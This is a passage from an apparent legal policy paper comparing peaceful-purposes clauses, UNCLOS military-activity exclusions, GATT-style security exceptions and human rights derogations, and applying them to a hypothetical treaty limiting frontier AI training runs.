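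Navies have continued to patrol, exercise and track one another's submarines. States disagree mainly about waters closer to shore. Damrosch (2016), in *Military Activities in the UNCLOS Compulsory Dispute Settlement System*, records that states have filed conflicting declarations about military exercises in the exclusive economic zone, the belt up to 200 nautical miles from a coast where the coastal state controls the resources. Brazil, India and Malaysia are on one side, and Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom are on the other.

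The naval powers could accept Articles 88 and 141 because the wording restricted them so little. They also got a way to keep disputes about their navies out of court.

### Who decides what is military

The convention generally lets one party take another to a court or arbitral tribunal without its consent. But under Article 298(1)(b), a state may declare that it does not accept these procedures for "disputes concerning military activities". The state is still bound by its duties, but other parties cannot use these procedures to enforce them in such disputes. Damrosch calls the option a central part of the bargain over compulsory dispute settlement, and Judge Gao, in *Three Ukrainian Naval Vessels (Separate Opinion Gao)*, described Article 298 as a compromise meant to win universal acceptance of the convention. Fewer than 25 of the 168 parties had used the military option by 2016, but they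 included China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom.

The convention does not define "military activities". A tribunal first interpreted the phrase in *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), a case that the Philippines brought against China. China had made an Article 298 declaration but refused to take part. One claim concerned Mischief Reef, where China put up a few structures in 1995 that it described as shelters for fishermen. By 1999 the site had a helipad and wharves, and by November 2015 China had created about 5.6 square kilometers of new land there.

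The tribunal held that it would not treat the construction as military when China had consistently denied that it was. It therefore had jurisdiction, and ruled that China had violated the Philippines' rights. Chinese officials had insisted for twenty years that the work was civilian, and President Xi Jinping had said that China did not intend to militarize the islands. The tribunal could easily have found a military purpose, though, because a Chinese spokesperson had mentioned "necessary military defense" in April 2015, along with a long list of civilian uses.

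The tribunal reached the opposite result at Second Thomas Shoal, where Chinese government ships had tried to stop the Philippines from resupplying troops stationed there. It called this a "quintessentially military situation", with armed forces on one side and a mix of military and paramilitary forces on the other, and declined to hear the claim even though China had not invoked the exception. The facts were so clear that the tribunal did not try to define the outer limits of "military activities".

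A weakness of the approach at Mischief Reef is that a government can benefit from choosing its label carefully. In that case the label "civilian" worked against China, because it gave the tribunal jurisdiction. But China still rejects the award and has spent the past decade expanding its islands, according to RFA's *Philippines marks 10 years since historic South China Sea court ruling* (2026).

A later case gave less weight to labels. In November 2018, Russian forces fired on three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, seized them and detained the 24 servicemen on board. Both countries had excluded disputes over military activities. Russia argued that the incident was military, although it had charged the sailors with the ordinary crime of crossing its border illegally. Ukraine, whose warships were involved, argued that it was law enforcement.

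In *Three Ukrainian Naval Vessels (Order of 25 May 2019)*, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) held that whether an activity is military depends primarily on "an objective evaluation of the nature of the activities". The type of ship and a party's own description are not decisive. The tribunal found that the underlying dispute concerned the rules for passing through the strait, which is not a military question. The coast guard had fired only after the vessels gave up and turned back, while trying to arrest them. The criminal charges also suggested law enforcement. The tribunal ordered Russia to release the ships and the men.

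This decision was provisional, so the tribunal needed only to find that jurisdiction was plausible. *Did ITLOS Just Kill the Military Activities Exemption in Article 298?* (Kraska, 2019) pointed out that a Russian naval corvette and a military aircraft took part in the operation. The arbitrators who later took up the case also disagreed with the tribunal. They unanimously found that events up to some point after the vessels left their anchorage were military activities, but that events after the arrest were not (Transnational Dispute Management, *Dispute Concerning the Detention of Ukrainian Naval Vessels and Servicemen*, 2022).

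Russia had asked those arbitrators for a much wider definition. According to the award published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, Russia's lawyers argued that "military" means simply "relating to the armed forces", and that an activity can be both military and law enforcement. They warned that a demanding test might give states a reason to escalate, presumably because more violence would make an incident more clearly military. Russia's definition is difficult to apply because countries organize their forces differently. In a separate case between the same countries, the tribunal observed in a 2020 award that one government may class a force as military when another would treat it as civilian, and that many states use soldiers for disaster relief.

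A state can try to avoid these arguments by reserving the decision for itself. When the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended joining the convention in 2004, it proposed a condition that each party has "the exclusive right to determine" whether its activities are military, with no review. The critics Jack Goldsmith and Jeremy Rabkin replied that the condition amounted to a reservation that the convention does not allow, so tribunals would still make the final decision. An April 2026 ruling on another part of Article 298 supports their prediction. According to Aceris Law's *Ukraine v. Russia UNCLOS Award on Environment and Navigation* (2026), the arbitrators held that a state cannot remove a dispute about a "historic bay" from their jurisdiction just by asserting that the bay is historic. They did not rule on military activities, but the same reasoning could easily apply to them.

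### Military value and visibility

The four treaties suggest when a government will accept a real limit on its armed forces.

| Activity | Military value when states negotiated | Could others see it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases in Antarctica | Low | Yes, through open inspection | Banned |
| Bases on the Moon | None yet | Yes, through tracking and visits | Banned |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Limited, since missiles could reach the same targets | Launches and orbits, yes | Banned |
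| Nuclear weapons on the seabed | Limited, since submarines carried them | Probably, because of their size | Banned |
| Military satellites | High | Yes, though not always their purpose | Allowed |
| Submarine surveillance on the seabed | High | With difficulty | Allowed |
| Naval patrols on the high seas | High | Surface ships, yes | Allowed |

The low value of the banned activities appears to have mattered more than their visibility. Surface fleets were easy to see, and the naval powers still kept them. Visibility helped when an activity was dispensable, because a government could then give it up without worrying much that its rivals had not. None of the four treaties bans an activity that was both valuable and easy to hide, but four is a small sample, and the same two superpowers shaped most of them.

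Frontier models are useful to militaries, and their military use is hard to detect. One model can plan supply routes, look for weaknesses in an enemy's software and summarize intercepted messages, so a government that gave up military use would lose a great deal. A satellite can photograph a large data center, but the photograph does not show what the chips are computing, and a military training run uses the same kind of calculations as a civilian one. Once training ends, someone can copy the finished model onto ordinary storage devices and move it to a classified network.

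A peaceful-purposes clause would also be harder to inspect for AI than for Antarctica. Inspectors in Antarctica know where the treaty applies, but a clause on AI would have to distinguish between uses of a technology that exists in many places. Nuclear safeguards and the chemical weapons treaty also distinguish between uses by purpose, but they cover physical materials that inspectors can measure.

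The American position on the seabed is a more promising model. The United States replaced a general ban on military use with a ban on one large, specific thing that others had a reasonable chance of finding. The equivalent in an AI treaty would be a limit on the size of training runs, whoever carries them out. Nobody would have to decide what "peaceful" means, but the problem of military value would remain, and the historical record suggests that this problem is harder to solve.

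### Cyber defense and intelligence analysis

The two readings would produce very different rules for work many governments now consider routine. Suppose a model searches software for flaws. On the non-military reading, a civilian agency could use it to protect hospitals, but an army could not use it to protect its own command network, because even defensive use there would be military. If the treaty copied the Antarctic Treaty's permission for military personnel, an army unit could also help protect the hospitals.

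On the non-aggressive reading, all of this would be lawful. A cyber command could probably also search a rival's software for flaws and store them for later. The clause would apply only when the government used or threatened force, after the model had done most of its work. The reading is therefore nearly useless as a limit on offensive preparation, since finding a flaw to repair it looks much the same as finding it to exploit it.

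Intelligence analysis is harder to classify. Using a model to locate a tank brigade from intercepted messages is military work, even if a civilian agency runs the model, while using it to find a drug smuggler from the same messages is probably police work. If judges followed ITLOS, they would give more weight to the task than to the agency's name, but they would need access to secret records to assess the task. Reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" would permit almost all of this analysis. International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage, so a problem would arise mainly where the analysis helped to plan an unlawful attack.

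### The classified run under both readings

Suppose that the hypothetical treaty on training runs also required parties to develop frontier models "exclusively for peaceful purposes". If the drafters added the Antarctic Treaty's ban on measures of a military nature, the defense ministry's run of about 5×10^25 FLOP would be unlawful even if the ministry notified the other parties. The ministry could proceed only if it was training the model for a peaceful purpose, such as civilian weather forecasting, and it would have to convince inspectors of that.

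If the drafters instead defined "peaceful" as Article 301 does, the run would be lawful, because training a model is neither a threat nor a use of force. But the ministry would still have to give notice of the run, test the model and admit inspectors, because a peaceful-purposes clause adds a restriction and leaves the treaty's other duties in place. Even with this weaker definition, the clause would therefore leave the other parties better informed than the exclusions in Article 3 would.

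If "peaceful" means non-military, an opt-out like Article 298(1)(b) would let the government keep the case away from a tribunal by calling the run military, but it would then be admitting a breach. Calling the run civilian would give it a defense, but a tribunal that followed the Mischief Reef ruling would accept that label and hear the case.

The ministry's best option might be to divide the run, as the arbitrators divided the incident near the Kerch Strait. It could spend the first 90 days training on public text and the last 10 on intercepted messages. The first stage would use 90 percent of the computation, or about 4.5×10^25 FLOP, and would look like any company's training run. Only the second stage would be obviously military in character, and it would use about 5×10^24 FLOP. If the treaty counted the stages separately, the second would fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the ministry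 would not have to notify it.

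## Security exceptions that each state judges for itself

The US Senate committee wanted each country alone to decide which of its naval activities were military, and trade law already gave governments a similar but more limited power. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), drafted in 1947, lets a party set aside its trade commitments for security reasons and gives it some say over whether those reasons are good enough. The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over the agreement in 1995. *Security Exceptions* (2025), a set of teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program, notes that negotiators copied the clause closely into the WTO's newer agreements on services and intellectual property. For decades, governments rarely invoked the clause and litigated it even less, according to Gladysz's *The National Security Exception in WTO Law* (2021). Most of the rulings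 on it date from 2019 or later.

### The wording of Article XXI

Paragraph (b) leaves each party free to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Three subparagraphs follow:

- (i) covers action concerning "fissionable materials", such as uranium and plutonium, and the substances that they come from;
- (ii) covers action concerning trade in "arms, ammunition and implements of war", or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment;
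- (iii) covers action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The words "which it considers necessary" make the exception self-judging, at least on whether a measure is necessary. A government that bans exports of a metal does not have to show that a milder measure would have failed. The agreement does not define "essential security interests", but the word "essential" implies that ordinary interests are not enough. The main legal dispute is whether "it considers" also governs the three subparagraphs. If it does, a government may decide for itself that an emergency exists; otherwise, a panel (the WTO's equivalent of a trial court) can check whether one does.

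Paragraph (a) gets less attention but would matter a great deal in an AI treaty. It allows a party to withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests, and it does not limit this right to listed circumstances. When *The National Security Exception at the WTO* was published, no panel had explicitly defined how a government's right to withhold information affects a panel's review of that government's reasons.

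### Clauses without "it considers"

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) explained the importance of these words in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had supported the Contra rebels, mined Nicaraguan harbors and imposed a trade embargo. A 1956 treaty between the two countries made an exception for measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The Court contrasted this with the GATT, whose exception covers what a party "considers necessary", and held that under the 1956 treaty it could judge necessity itself. It found that the mining and the attacks on ports and oil installations could not possibly have been necessary, and it was not persuaded that the embargo was necessary. It took the same approach in 2003 to American attacks on Iranian oil platforms.

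Investment cases against Argentina show how unpredictable this kind of review can be. After the country's economy collapsed in 2001, American investors sued under a 1991 treaty over its emergency measures. That treaty also used the plain word "necessary". One tribunal held Argentina liable and awarded the gas company CMS $133 million. Another, hearing a claim by the energy company LG&E, excused Argentina from liability for about seventeen months of the same crisis.

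Part of the disagreement was about the legal test. The tribunals in CMS, Enron and Sempra read the necessity defense from general international law into the treaty clause. That defense applies only if the measure was the sole way to meet a grave and imminent peril and the state did not contribute to the situation. Committees that reviewed the awards objected that a treaty exception determines whether the treaty's duties apply at all, a view close to Henckels's, whereas necessity excuses a breach that has already occurred. The Sempra committee annulled the whole award over this mistake. The CMS committee criticized the tribunal's reasoning but left the damages in place and annulled only an unrelated finding, although later tribunals have listed CMS among the awards annulled for the same reason as Sempra.

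A government still has some latitude when a security exception omits the words "it considers". In 2017 a tribunal applying the clause in the investment treaty between Germany and India held that it owed some deference to the government's judgment and would not require proof that a measure was the only possible one. It limited that deference because unreasonable uses of the exception could otherwise make the treaty's protections worthless.

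After its defeat in the ICJ, the United States began to write "it considers necessary" into its own treaties.

### The test in the Russian transit case

In January 2016 Russia stopped road and rail freight bound for Kazakhstan from crossing its border with Ukraine, and it later extended the restriction to freight for the Kyrgyz Republic. Shippers had to go through Belarus. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia invoked subparagraph (iii) and argued that the panel had jurisdiction only to record that it had done so. In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (WTO, 2019), the first WTO ruling on Article XXI, the panel rejected this argument and set out a three-stage test.

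The panel first reviewed the circumstances objectively. It reasoned that whether a war or emergency exists is a matter of fact, and that the list would have no purpose if each state could decide for itself whether its action was on it. The panel defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences between governments are not enough by themselves. The panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had met this definition since 2014, without having to decide who was to blame. It relied on public evidence, including a UN General Assembly resolution that recognized an armed conflict and other countries' sanctions on Russia.

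The panel then defined essential security interests as those that concern a state's basic functions of defending its territory and people from external threats and keeping order at home. A government can generally decide for itself which interests qualify, but it must act in good faith, which rules out presenting ordinary trade protection as a security matter. It must also describe the interest in enough detail to show that it is genuine. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more detail a panel will expect. Russia had referred to the emergency only indirectly, but the panel accepted this because the situation was so close to war.

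Finally, the panel asked only whether the transit restrictions were "not implausible as measures protective of" Russia's security interests, according to a passage reproduced in *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019). Restricting freight across a hostile border easily met that standard. The panel let Russia decide whether the restrictions were necessary.

The panel rejected Russia's argument about jurisdiction but found that Russia had not broken WTO rules, although several of the restrictions would have looked unlawful in normal times. The WTO's members adopted the report on April 26, 2019, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, and neither side appealed. The case established that panels can review the exception, but because Russia won, it did not test whether a government would obey an unfavorable ruling.

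The plausibility stage rules out very few measures. *Separating the Political from the Economic* found obvious economic motives for Russia's restrictions and argued that they cast doubt on its good faith. But a measure with a commercial motive can still be plausibly connected to security, and the panel's test provides no good way to separate commercial motives from security ones.

### Rulings against governments

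A dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia shows that a state can fail the test. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut off relations with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then began copying the programs of beIN, a Qatari sports network. Saudi Arabia prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to protect its rights and did not prosecute beoutQ. Qatar complained under the WTO's intellectual property agreement, which has a nearly identical security exception.

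The panel's June 2020 report examined each measure separately. It accepted that there was an emergency and that Saudi Arabia had stated its security interest adequately. It also found a plausible link between that interest and the restriction on lawyers, which was part of a general policy of ending contact with Qataris. But it found no connection between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute a commercial pirate, which also harmed sports organizations from other countries, so the emergency did not justify that failure.

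Saudi Arabia appealed, which stopped the report from taking effect because the WTO's Appellate Body had been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. The United States had blocked the appointment of judges to it. The two governments restored relations in 2021 and ended the dispute in April 2022. Qatar agreed not to seek adoption of the report.

In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States in two groups of cases. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged the 25 percent steel and 10 percent aluminum tariffs that the first Trump administration imposed in 2018. The United States argued that excess production abroad was weakening industries that its security depended on. The panels held that this excess capacity was not a serious enough international problem to count as an emergency. Hong Kong had challenged a 2020 US rule requiring its goods to be labeled "China",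 which was introduced after Beijing imposed a new security law on the territory. That panel acknowledged that the United States and other countries were concerned about events in Hong Kong. But it read "emergency" to require something close to a breakdown in relations, and the two sides were still trading and cooperating in many areas.

Both groups of cases ended at the first stage of the test from the Russian case, so the panels never considered good faith. The United States announced that the rulings would not lead it to remove the metal tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed all of the reports to the Appellate Body, which had no members by then, so the WTO could not adopt the reports. The only WTO report on the security exception that has taken legal effect is therefore the one in the Russian case, where Russia relied on the exception and won.

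### The American argument

The United States maintains that the whole of Article XXI(b) is self-judging. In the Russian case it told the panel that security questions are "political matters not susceptible for review" by the WTO, a submission quoted in *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024). There is a serious legal argument for this position.

The grammatical argument is that "which" opens a single clause running from "it considers necessary" to the end of each subparagraph, so the state judges everything in that clause. On this reading, the list still guides governments deciding whether to use the exception and gives other members a standard for criticizing them. Early practice offers some support. When Ghana boycotted Portuguese goods in 1961, it asserted that each party was the sole judge of its essential security needs.

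There are also practical reasons to let each state judge for itself. A panel of three trade specialists has no intelligence service, and a government may be unable to show them the evidence that would persuade them. If they are wrong, they don't bear the consequences. A government that believes it is in danger would probably ignore their ruling anyway, which would damage the court without changing the policy. The United States adds that other members can still bring a different type of complaint, which seeks compensation for lost trade without alleging that anyone broke the rules.

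The textual objection to the American reading is that it makes the list nearly pointless. If negotiators had wanted each government to decide the entire question, they could have stopped after "essential security interests". The words "taken in time of war" also describe when an action occurred, which is a strange thing to leave to the opinion of the state that took it. During the negotiations in 1947, an American delegate warned against making the exception so broad that countries could adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security". *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* argues that later practice does not support a wholly self-judging reading. One of its examples is Sweden, which in 1975 tried to justify import quotas on shoes by the need for a domestic supply in case of war. Other governments openly doubted this justification, and Sweden dropped the quotas within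 two years.

The practical argument is weaker than it looks, because the panels never asked for secrets. The Russian panel used UN resolutions and published sanctions, and the American cases depended on facts reported in newspapers. The panels agree with the United States that the government decides what is necessary, which is the question where secret intelligence would matter most. The critics therefore have the better reading of the text, but the prediction that a powerful government would not comply has proved correct.

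### The footnote in Seda v. Colombia

If ordinary self-judging wording does not prevent review, a government can try stronger wording. The trade agreement between the United States and Colombia, like the US agreement with Peru, has a footnote under which, once a party invokes the security exception in arbitration, "the tribunal or panel hearing the matter shall find that the exception applies". The exception is not limited to listed circumstances and covers any measure that a party considers necessary to protect its own essential security interests.

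In *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* (2024), a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes, had to apply this wording. A legal commentary, *Angel Samuel Seda and Others v Colombia*, describes the award as the first publicly known one on a security exception with the words "it considers necessary". The claimants were American investors in a luxury property development in Medellín. According to IISD's *Colombia successfully invokes essential security interest exception*, prosecutors had told them that the land was free of legal claims, but in 2016 the state began proceedings to confiscate it. A convicted drug trafficker had controlled the land until 2004, and over the next three years it went through at least ten transactions involving eight owners.

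Colombia did not mention essential security until its last written submission. It had previously defended the confiscation as a matter of public welfare, so the investors called the new argument a tactical afterthought. The United States intervened to support Colombia's reading of the treaty, arguing that the footnote barred even a review for good faith and that only the two governments could ensure that neither abused the exception. When the tribunal asked what an investor could do about an arbitrary invocation, the American representative suggested that the investor ask its own government for help, but had no specific process in mind.

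The ICSID tribunal agreed that the clause was self-judging and that the footnote pointed toward a fixed result. But it held that someone still had to make the finding, and it would not give up all review without explicit wording. It had an example of such wording from India and Singapore, which had agreed that a party's security decisions "shall be non-justiciable" and that no tribunal could review their merits. Colombia itself had signed a similar declaration with India in 2009. Since the agreement with the United States had no comparable language, the tribunal conducted what it called a "light-touch" review of good faith, using the plausibility standard from the Russian transit case.

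Colombia passed this test because the fight against drug trafficking was clearly a security interest and the land's history connected the confiscation to that fight. The tribunal also accepted Colombia's late invocation of the exception, because the treaty set no deadline and a complex criminal investigation can reveal new facts over time. It then dismissed the case without deciding whether Colombia had treated the investors unlawfully. The investors had argued that Colombia could keep the land but should still pay for it. The tribunal rejected this because compensation under the treaty depends on a breach, and the exception meant there was none.

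*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2025) criticizes the tribunal for setting a threshold that governments cannot realistically meet, and for restricting the parties' power to define their own exception after promising not to. The criticism is fair about the footnote, because "shall find that the exception applies" is about as clear as drafting usually gets. But it overstates the difficulty of the threshold, which India and Singapore seem to have met. The review did not change the result. The investors asked ICSID to annul the award, and ICSID scheduled a hearing for May 4 and 5, 2026.

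### Duties to give notice and reasons

In October 2025 another tribunal made good-faith review somewhat stricter. *Riverside Coffee, LLC v. Republic of Nicaragua* (ICSID, 2025) concerned an avocado and forestry plantation that armed men, many of them reportedly former Contras, occupied in the summer of 2018 during nationwide unrest. President Daniel Ortega had ordered the police to stay in their barracks, and the government chose to negotiate with the occupiers. The last of them left in August 2021. The American owner alleged that Nicaragua had failed to protect the property and had then expropriated it. It initially claimed $644 million and later reduced this to $241 million. Nicaragua invoked the security exception in the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, which covers measures a party "considers necessary" and has neither a list nor a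 footnote.

The tribunal accepted that it could not review whether the measure was necessary, but it held that good faith had two requirements. The measure must have a reasonable or plausible connection to an essential security interest, and the government must invoke the exception in due time, so that other parties and their investors know that the treaty does not cover the measure. Ortega's order to the police met both requirements. He had announced it in a nationally televised interview, which the tribunal treated as sufficient notice even though he did not mention the treaty.

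The ICSID tribunal held that the exception covered Nicaragua's conduct regarding the plantation only until the end of July 2018, when by Nicaragua's own account the unrest had subsided. The tribunal recognized that the country remained generally tense until the end of the year. Nicaragua still won the case because the tribunal found that it had made reasonable efforts to protect the property.

*Essential Security Interests Exceptions and the Limits of Self-Judgment* points out that the treaty does not require notice, and considers the July cutoff strict for a form of review that is supposed to be lenient. The two awards are hard to reconcile on timing. Colombia could invoke its exception years after the event, in the middle of a lawsuit, whereas Nicaragua needed to have given some public sign when it acted. Neither award binds later tribunals, but a government that wants to rely on a self-judging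 clause would be prudent to announce this early, which is difficult when the program is secret.

In 2008, the ICJ ruled on France's refusal to give Djibouti its file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge whose body was found in Djibouti in 1995. A treaty on criminal cooperation allowed France to refuse if it considered that helping was likely to harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. A French investigating judge had refused because the file contained intelligence material. The Court recognized that France had very wide discretion but held that France must use it in good faith. It found that the judge's reasons were within the exception.

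France lost on a smaller point, because a separate article of the treaty required a state to give reasons for any refusal and France had told Djibouti only that it could not comply. The Court held that even a bare reference to the security clause would not have been enough. A brief explanation was needed because it lets the refusing state show good faith and may let the other state change its request to avoid the difficulty. France could have given one in a sentence or two without revealing the intelligence material. The Court treated its finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy, and France did not have to hand over the file. Because the duty to give reasons came from the treaty's text, the judgment does not establish that every state using a self-judging clause must explain itself.

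| Wording | Example | What judges reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| "necessary" | United States–Nicaragua treaty, 1956 | Whether the measure was in fact necessary |
| "considers necessary", with a list | GATT Article XXI(b) | Whether a listed circumstance existed; good faith on the rest |
| "considers necessary", no list | US–Central America trade agreement | Timely notice and a plausible link |
| The same, plus "shall find that the exception applies" | US–Colombia trade agreement | Good faith and a plausible link |
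| "non-justiciable" | India–Singapore agreement | The text rules out review of the merits |

### A self-judging clause without a court

An AI treaty might have no outside body to review whether a state invoked a security exception in good faith, since governments could follow the Council of Europe convention and leave out compulsory dispute settlement. The duty of good faith would still bind every party, but each government would judge its rivals' good faith for itself, as the United States proposed in the Colombian case. It would often have only the evidence those rivals chose to release.

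Trade law relies partly on the threat of retaliation to discourage abuse. If one country blocks another's steel, the second can usually tax the first's exports. Retaliation in kind works poorly for dangerous training runs, because if a government that suspects a rival of abusing the exception suspends its own duty to notify or test, two programs will be unsupervised. Other penalties, such as limits on chip exports, would avoid this problem if the complaining state controlled something the other needed.

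A duty to give reasons would be more useful because it does not depend on a judge. If a government must say when it withholds a notification, name the general interest involved and explain the connection in a few sentences, other parties can compare the explanation with what they already know. They can also see how often each government uses the exception.

The drafters would have to protect this duty from the exception. Article XXI and the American clauses modelled on it begin with the words "Nothing in this Agreement", which cover every obligation in the treaty. A government could therefore invoke the exception to avoid reporting that it had used it, particularly since paragraph (a) lets it withhold information. A sentence placing the duties of notice and explanation outside the exception would close this gap. Derogation clauses in human rights treaties have long contained duties of this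 kind.

### The classified run under two clauses

Suppose first that the hypothetical treaty on training runs copies Article XXI of the GATT word for word and provides for arbitration. The defense ministry carries out its run of about 5×10^25 FLOP without giving notice, testing the model or admitting inspectors.

The ministry could rely on paragraph (a) to withhold a notification, because a notice is information and the government may decide that disclosing it would harm its security. No war or emergency is required. Whether the paragraph covers inspection is less certain, because it mentions only a duty to "furnish" information. A government could argue that opening a building to inspectors has the same effect, but the words do not fit perfectly.

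The ministry cannot avoid the duty to test in this way, since it could run the tests in its own laboratory, so it would need paragraph (b). A training run does not involve fissionable material, and it is not traffic in goods, although the purchase of the 15,000 chips might be. The only remaining ground is an emergency in international relations. A tribunal would quickly accept this ground if the country were at war, but the rulings on steel and Hong Kong suggest that the country would lose if it pointed only to competition with a rival's AI program. Even in wartime, a tribunal that followed the Saudi case would examine each omission separately. Keeping the run secret has an obvious link to defense, but skipping a safety test whose results would have stayed secret does not, unless the ministry could plausibly say that it had no time to test.

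However, drafters would probably not copy the list unchanged. If they updated subparagraph (ii) to cover models and computing services that supply a military establishment, the ministry's run would qualify in peace as well as war. A short list limits the exception only if it omits the activity the treaty is meant to regulate.

The ministry would find a clause like the one in *Seda* much easier to invoke. That agreement's information paragraph extends to a duty to "allow access to" information, which fits inspections well. The paragraph on measures has no list, so the government could cite military competition without proving an emergency. The footnote applies to both paragraphs. A tribunal that followed the Colombian award would still ask whether the government was honest and whether the link was plausible. A defense ministry training a model for defense would almost certainly pass, except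 perhaps on the untested model.

The government could have more trouble with timing. Suppose another country discovers the data center on day 60, and the government invokes the exception the next day. By then the ministry has used about 3×10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold. Under the Colombian award, the late invocation could cover the whole run, but under the Nicaraguan award, the first 60 days could fall outside the exception because nobody had notice that the government was relying on it. The government could protect itself by announcing in advance that it would apply the exception to classified AI programs in general. If a televised interview about police deployments was enough notice, such an announcement might be too, and it would reveal very little.

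Without arbitration, the footnote would have no effect, because it applies only to tribunals. The GATT-style list would still be of some use, because other governments could point out that there was no war or emergency, which anyone can check against public facts. Under the *Seda* wording, they would have to argue that the ministry did not sincerely consider its secrecy necessary, and they would have almost no way to show it.

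## Derogations that must be notified and can be reviewed

Human rights treaties require governments to give notice of a derogation and explain it, which Article XXI of the GATT does not, and they let outside bodies review the decision. The main derogation clauses are Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Their wording is similar because the European Convention drew on a UN draft of the Covenant.

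### The conditions for a valid derogation

The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) defines an emergency threatening "the life of the nation" as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and endangers the organized life of the community. A crisis in one region can qualify, as terrorism in Northern Ireland did. The danger must be actual or imminent, but a government need not wait for disaster before acting. The Covenant also requires the government to proclaim the emergency officially.

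Judges decide whether the situation strictly required a measure by asking whether ordinary laws would have been enough, whether safeguards limited the new powers and whether the government regularly reviewed the need for those powers. In 1993 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain could hold terrorism suspects in Northern Ireland for up to seven days without bringing them before a judge. Three years later it rejected a detention of at least fourteen days in southeastern Turkey, where suspects had fewer safeguards.

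Both treaties list rights that states cannot suspend even in an emergency. These include the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment, and the right to life, although the European convention makes an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war. The Covenant's list is longer and also includes freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

A derogating government usually gives notice in a letter with copies of the relevant laws. Under Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, it may act first but must give notice soon afterward. Reviewers accepted a notice sent after twelve days but rejected delays of three and four months. Article 15 does not apply without an official public notice of the derogation.

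Neither treaty limits how long a derogation can last. The European Court of Human Rights has never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary, and its *Guide sur l'article 15 de la Convention européenne des droits de l'homme* (2025) still records no such rule. A government must report when its measures end, though the report can come late. Moldova's emergency ended on December 30, 2023, but Moldova did not notify the Council of Europe until April 11, 2024, according to Overheid.nl's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms*, a Dutch government record of the notices.

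Reviewers usually defer to a government on whether an emergency exists, but not always. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the European Court of Human Rights, rejected the emergency that Greece's military rulers had declared after their coup. In 2021 the court found that Armenia had not shown that post-election protests threatened the life of the nation.

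### Detention without trial in the United Kingdom

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the British Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if it could not deport them because they might be tortured abroad. This conflicted with the right to liberty, so the government filed a notice of derogation. No other European state derogated in response to the attacks.

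The detainees sued, and in December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency but found the detentions disproportionate and discriminatory. Some British citizens posed a similar threat, yet the government had not found it necessary to detain them without trial. The foreign suspects were also free to leave for any country that would take them, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that they were too dangerous to release. Parliament abolished the scheme in 2005.

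In *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights agreed with the Lords. It accepted that the emergency was real, and even took into account the London bombings of July 2005, which happened years after the notice. But it found that the government had distinguished unjustifiably between citizens and foreigners. ECHR Blog's *Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today* (2009) adds that the court also found violations of the rights to challenge detention and to receive compensation.

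Part of the evidence was secret. Special advocates, lawyers with security clearance, could see it but could not freely discuss it with the detainees afterward. The court accepted some secrecy but held that a detainee must learn enough about the allegations to answer them, and found that some of these men had not. Judges can therefore review a security measure without making the whole file public.

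The case is good evidence that outside review can work, but the review was slow. The European judgment came more than seven years after the notice and almost four years after the scheme ended. The domestic ruling had more practical effect, but it depended on detainees who had the right to sue and a strong reason to do so, and a secret training run has no obvious equivalent of these detainees.

### Ukraine's notices since 2015

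Ukraine filed its first derogation notices in June 2015, after Russia had annexed Crimea and fighting had begun in the east. The Council of Europe's *Legal analysis of the derogation made by Ukraine under Article 15* (2022) treats everything since then as one continuous derogation, because the reason has not changed. Until 2022 the notices covered only Crimea and the contested parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. After the full-scale invasion, martial law covered the whole country.

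The analysis found that Ukraine had met the key conditions, although its notices listed some rights that no state may suspend. A derogation from those rights has no effect. Ukraine also suspended parts of the right to a fair trial. It withdrew that suspension in 2019, after it had made no difference in two European cases, and restored it in March 2022.

Some of Ukraine's notices were prompt. The Council of Europe received one on March 2, 2022, six days after the invasion began. But it learned only on June 21 of measures that had taken effect on May 1. An earlier delay was much longer. In August 2014, Ukraine adopted a law that let prosecutors approve the detention of terrorism suspects for up to 30 days without a court order, but it did not report the law until June 2015.

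Ukraine extends martial law for 90 days at a time and sends a notice after each extension. The notice that took effect on August 3, 2026, reproduced in the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (2026), came with only one page of explanation. In October, parliament approved the 21st extension since the full-scale invasion, until January 29, 2027, according to iPress' *Рада продовжила воєнний стан та мобілізацію до 29 січня 2027 року*.

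The war has continued, so these renewals do not show that Ukraine is abusing the procedure. Ukraine has also narrowed the derogation at times. In April 2024 it shortened its list of restrictions, according to Ukrinform's *MFA clarifies what it means to derogate from obligations*. *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, a statistical study of state practice, is more critical of the system in general and argues that states misuse Article 15 for long, entrenched emergencies. Ukraine's case suggests a more limited criticism, that a duty to renew makes a government repeat its reasons without requiring it to end the derogation.

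### Who files notices

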